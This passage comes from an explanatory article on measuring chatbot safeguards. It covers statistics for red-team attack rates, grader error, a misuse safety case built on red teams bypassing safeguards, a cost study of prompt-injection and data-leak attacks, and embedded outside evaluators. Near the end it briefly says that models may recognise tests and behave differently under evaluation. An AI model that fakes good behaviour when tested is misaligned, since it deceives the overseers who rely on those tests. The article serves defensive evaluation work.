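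Repeated attempts on the same targets also provide less information than the same number of attempts on new ones. With m runs per target and a correlation of ρ between runs on the same target, the effective number of attempts is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Alotaibi and Ahmed's undefended runs had a correlation of about 0.62. At that level, three runs on each of 100 targets are equivalent to 300/2.24, or about 134, independent attempts.

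Testing configurations on the same targets makes comparisons between them more precise. Suppose attacks succeed on 30 of 100 targets without a defence and on 20 with it. If the two tests used different targets, the 95% interval for the reduction would be about 10 ± 12 points, so the defence might do nothing. If they used the same targets, and attacks succeeded on 15 only without the defence and on five only with it, the interval would be about 10 ± 8.5 points.

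### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose the grader flags a share a of truly harmful answers and a share b of harmless ones. If the true attack success rate is p, the expected measured rate is m = ap + b(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (m − b)/(a − b).

If the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a measured rate of 20% becomes (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 17.6%.

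The correction works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in every configuration. Suppose a new defence has no effect on harm but makes the chatbot surround its harmful answers with warnings, and the grader now detects only 60% of those answers. The measured rate drops to 14.7%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 11.4%, so the defence wrongly appears to have prevented a third of successful attacks.

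A sound procedure estimates the grader's error rates separately for each configuration, using answers that people have labelled. This is hard when the defence is strong, because there are few harmful answers to check. In that case, the tester can label every flagged answer and a random sample of the others. When harmful answers are rare, the formula that corrects for grader error can give a negative rate, for instance when the grader flags 3% of answers and its usual false-alarm rate is 5%. The interval around the final estimate should also include the uncertainty in the grader's error rates, which is often larger than the sampling error in the attack itself.

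A sound evaluation also calculates what share of the blocked requests are harmless. Arp and colleagues warn that when attacks are rare, a defence can have a good detection rate but poor precision. Suppose a guard model blocks 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests, and one request in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 99 attacks and 999 harmless requests, so about 91% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

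### The misuse safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for an imaginary developer whose chatbot could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and a budget of less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The developer has to show that the chatbot adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

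The procedure mainly measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps leading to the harm. The developer then pays a red team of contractors to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to these requests, and records how many each member has fulfilled after each hour of work. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. The contractors earn a bonus for succeeding and own no shares in the developer, so they have no reason to hold back.

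The red team attacks the chatbot's refusal training, its classifiers for requests and answers, and its patching all at once, so any interference between these safeguards affects the measured hours. Patching means retraining the models every 24 hours to resist newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could use it on the whole set of requests before the next patch, while a real novice could make use of only a few answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore also patches after every three fulfilled requests.

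Account bans would constantly interrupt the red team, so the developer measures their effect separately. Members keep their accounts, but each time the system would have banned them, the developer adds to their score the number of hours it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. A second team measures that time. If a member spends 20 hours on jailbreaks and would have been banned five times, at six hours per ban, their score is 50 hours.

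This method allows for some interaction, because clumsier jailbreaks lead to more bans. But counting the same time for every ban assumes that the fifth new account takes as long as the first. If the first takes ten hours and each later one takes an hour, the total is only 34 hours, and the safety case overestimates the protection. The second team would need to test repeated bans to find this out.

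The developer then converts hours into risk. Suppose 100 novices a year make an attempt, and half give up after 30 days and half after 90. With the unprotected chatbot, their chance of success is 1% after 10 days, 4% after 30 and 10% after 90. The expected number of successes is 50 × 4% + 50 × 10% = 7. If getting past the safeguards triples the time needed for the same progress, the chances after 30 and 90 days fall to 1% and 4%, and the expected number falls to 2.5. If one novice a year would succeed without any chatbot, the protected chatbot adds 1.5 successes. The developer multiplies this by the expected damage per success and compares the result with the threshold. (All these figures are invented.)

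The calculation assumes that the chatbot affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that attempts are independent. Dependence between attempts wouldn't change the expected number of successes if each novice's chance stayed the same. But a jailbreak published online raises everyone's chance at once. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case separately by making all the safeguards fail on one day. With their example settings, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a developer who promises to respond within a month has enough time. The simulation assumes that the published jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts, which seems optimistic.

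The biggest assumption about interaction, made earlier in the argument, is that novices can cause this kind of harm through only one pathway. The only evidence for it is expert judgement of the model's capabilities. If attackers can switch to another pathway when the safeguards make the first too slow, the hours measured on the first are a poor guide to the total risk. Clymer and colleagues accept that the method is better suited to harms with few pathways, and that it works poorly when a handful of answers or a few days are enough to cause harm. They call their risk calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

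### Return on control

Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, express the value of a defence in money. They built a question-answering service from a small DeepSeek model and a collection of invented names and social security numbers. An automated scanner then tried five classes of attack: leaks of personal data, instructions hidden in retrieved documents, instructions in the prompt, prompts written by an attacking model, and attempts to make the model repeat the attacker's text.

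If s of n attempts succeed, they estimate the success rate as (s + 1)/(n + 2), so the estimated risk stays above zero even when every attempt fails. All 50 attempts to extract personal data succeeded, which gives 51/52, or 98%. They assume that such a leak costs between $5,000 and $500,000, most likely $50,000, with an average of $185,000. The expected loss is therefore about $181,000. They simulated each class 10,000 times and added the five losses. Return on control is the reduction in expected loss divided by the cost of the defence, which they set at $30,000 for all three defences.

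| Defence | Expected loss | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | $313,712 | – |
| Access control | $18,966 | $9.83 |
| Redaction of personal data | $134,425 | $5.97 |
| Output filter | $312,256 | $0.05 |

Moulton and colleagues tested each defence only on its own. An operator who added the savings would expect access control and redaction together to prevent $474,033 in losses, more than the total expected loss of $313,712. Access control leaves only $18,966 of expected loss, and redaction can't save more than that. Redaction returns almost $6 per dollar spent when used alone, but it would lose money for an operator who already had access control, because it would then return at most $0.63 per dollar.

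Adding up the five losses also assumes that each class of attack happens once and that the damage from each doesn't overlap. A real attacker might use only the easiest route, or might use a hidden instruction to extract personal data already counted under the first class.

Some results need caution for other reasons. The output filter's small return is noise from the simulation. With the filter in place, four classes of attack succeeded as often as before and the fifth slightly more often, so the expected loss should have risen a little. The researchers modelled access control by making the personal records unavailable to everyone. They didn't measure how this affected legitimate users, and it isn't clear why it also stopped all 500 prompt injections. The researchers ran each set of attacks once per defence and didn't adapt the attacks.

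The equal cost is a deliberate simplification, but it means the ranking reflects only the losses prevented. If redaction cost less than about $18,000 and access control still cost $30,000, redaction would have the higher return.

### From results to a decision

The safety case compares the remaining risk with a threshold, while return on control compares the reduction in risk with its price. Either measure can mislead on its own. Redaction had a high return on control, but every prompt injection still succeeded. A developer who looks only at the threshold may pay for defences that add no protection.

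An operator can apply the two rules in order, first discarding every configuration whose interval for remaining risk extends above the threshold, then choosing among the rest by their drawbacks, including false refusals and side effects on other risks. If the threshold in the 96-run example is an attack success rate of 25%, only two configurations come close to passing, B with C and all three together, each with a measured rate of 20%. With 100 targets and a single run, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 27%, so neither passes. With 400 targets, the limit falls to about 23%, so both pass and the operator can leave out A.

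That limit covers only sampling error, and an untested attack may do better. The operator can allow for this by setting a stricter threshold, but how much stricter is a matter of judgement. Clymer and colleagues caution that very conservative estimates can amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies without good reason.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outsiders who can only send prompts to a finished chatbot can attack the whole stack, but they can't switch off a layer, see which layer blocked a request, or check how the developer graded its own tests. The fifth and seventh steps therefore require the developer's cooperation.

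In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto publication.

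A developer's power to redact can prevent readers from checking an evaluator's reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also had the right to tell readers this, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where they have to take its word. The report concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not the company's safeguards, but the same difficulty would arise with a report on a stack.

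In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will have access only to agreed areas, but may explain those limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Testing the finished model can't provide this outside check on the company's measurements. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

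Inside access also affects when testing can happen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version, shortly before release, come too late for risks from a company's internal use of the model. They also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo Research adds that models may recognise a test. The 2025 safety case assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in use, partly because models then seemed unable to fake good behaviour reliably. A developer who reuses that argument should check whether it still holds for the current model.

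Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for embedded evaluators' access or reports, and no settled way to fund them. Until standards exist, an evaluator's report on a stack of defences should at least state which layers the evaluator could switch off and who chose the attacks.

### Cost against completeness

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the field already asks too much of defences compared with attacks. An attack paper needs to break only one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models, data sets and adapted attacks without making the system less useful. Zhang counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences among those cited in 16 reviews of the field. The count can't show that strict evaluation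 caused the difference.

The standard is unequal partly because an attacker may need only one success, while a defence has to prevent all of them. But designers can reduce the burden by claiming less, because showing that a defence stops one route on one kind of model takes a much smaller experiment than showing that it secures any chatbot. Sharing code also helps. Carlini and colleagues report that in the 2018 study of nine published defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them.

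If the budget is still too small, testers can drop configurations that nobody would deploy, or stop once an attack has shown that the stack fails the threshold. Replacing adapted attacks with stock ones or leaving out the undefended control does more harm, because either change can make a weak stack look strong. An operator who can run only one experiment should attack the full stack and the undefended system with the same budget, adapting the attacks to each.
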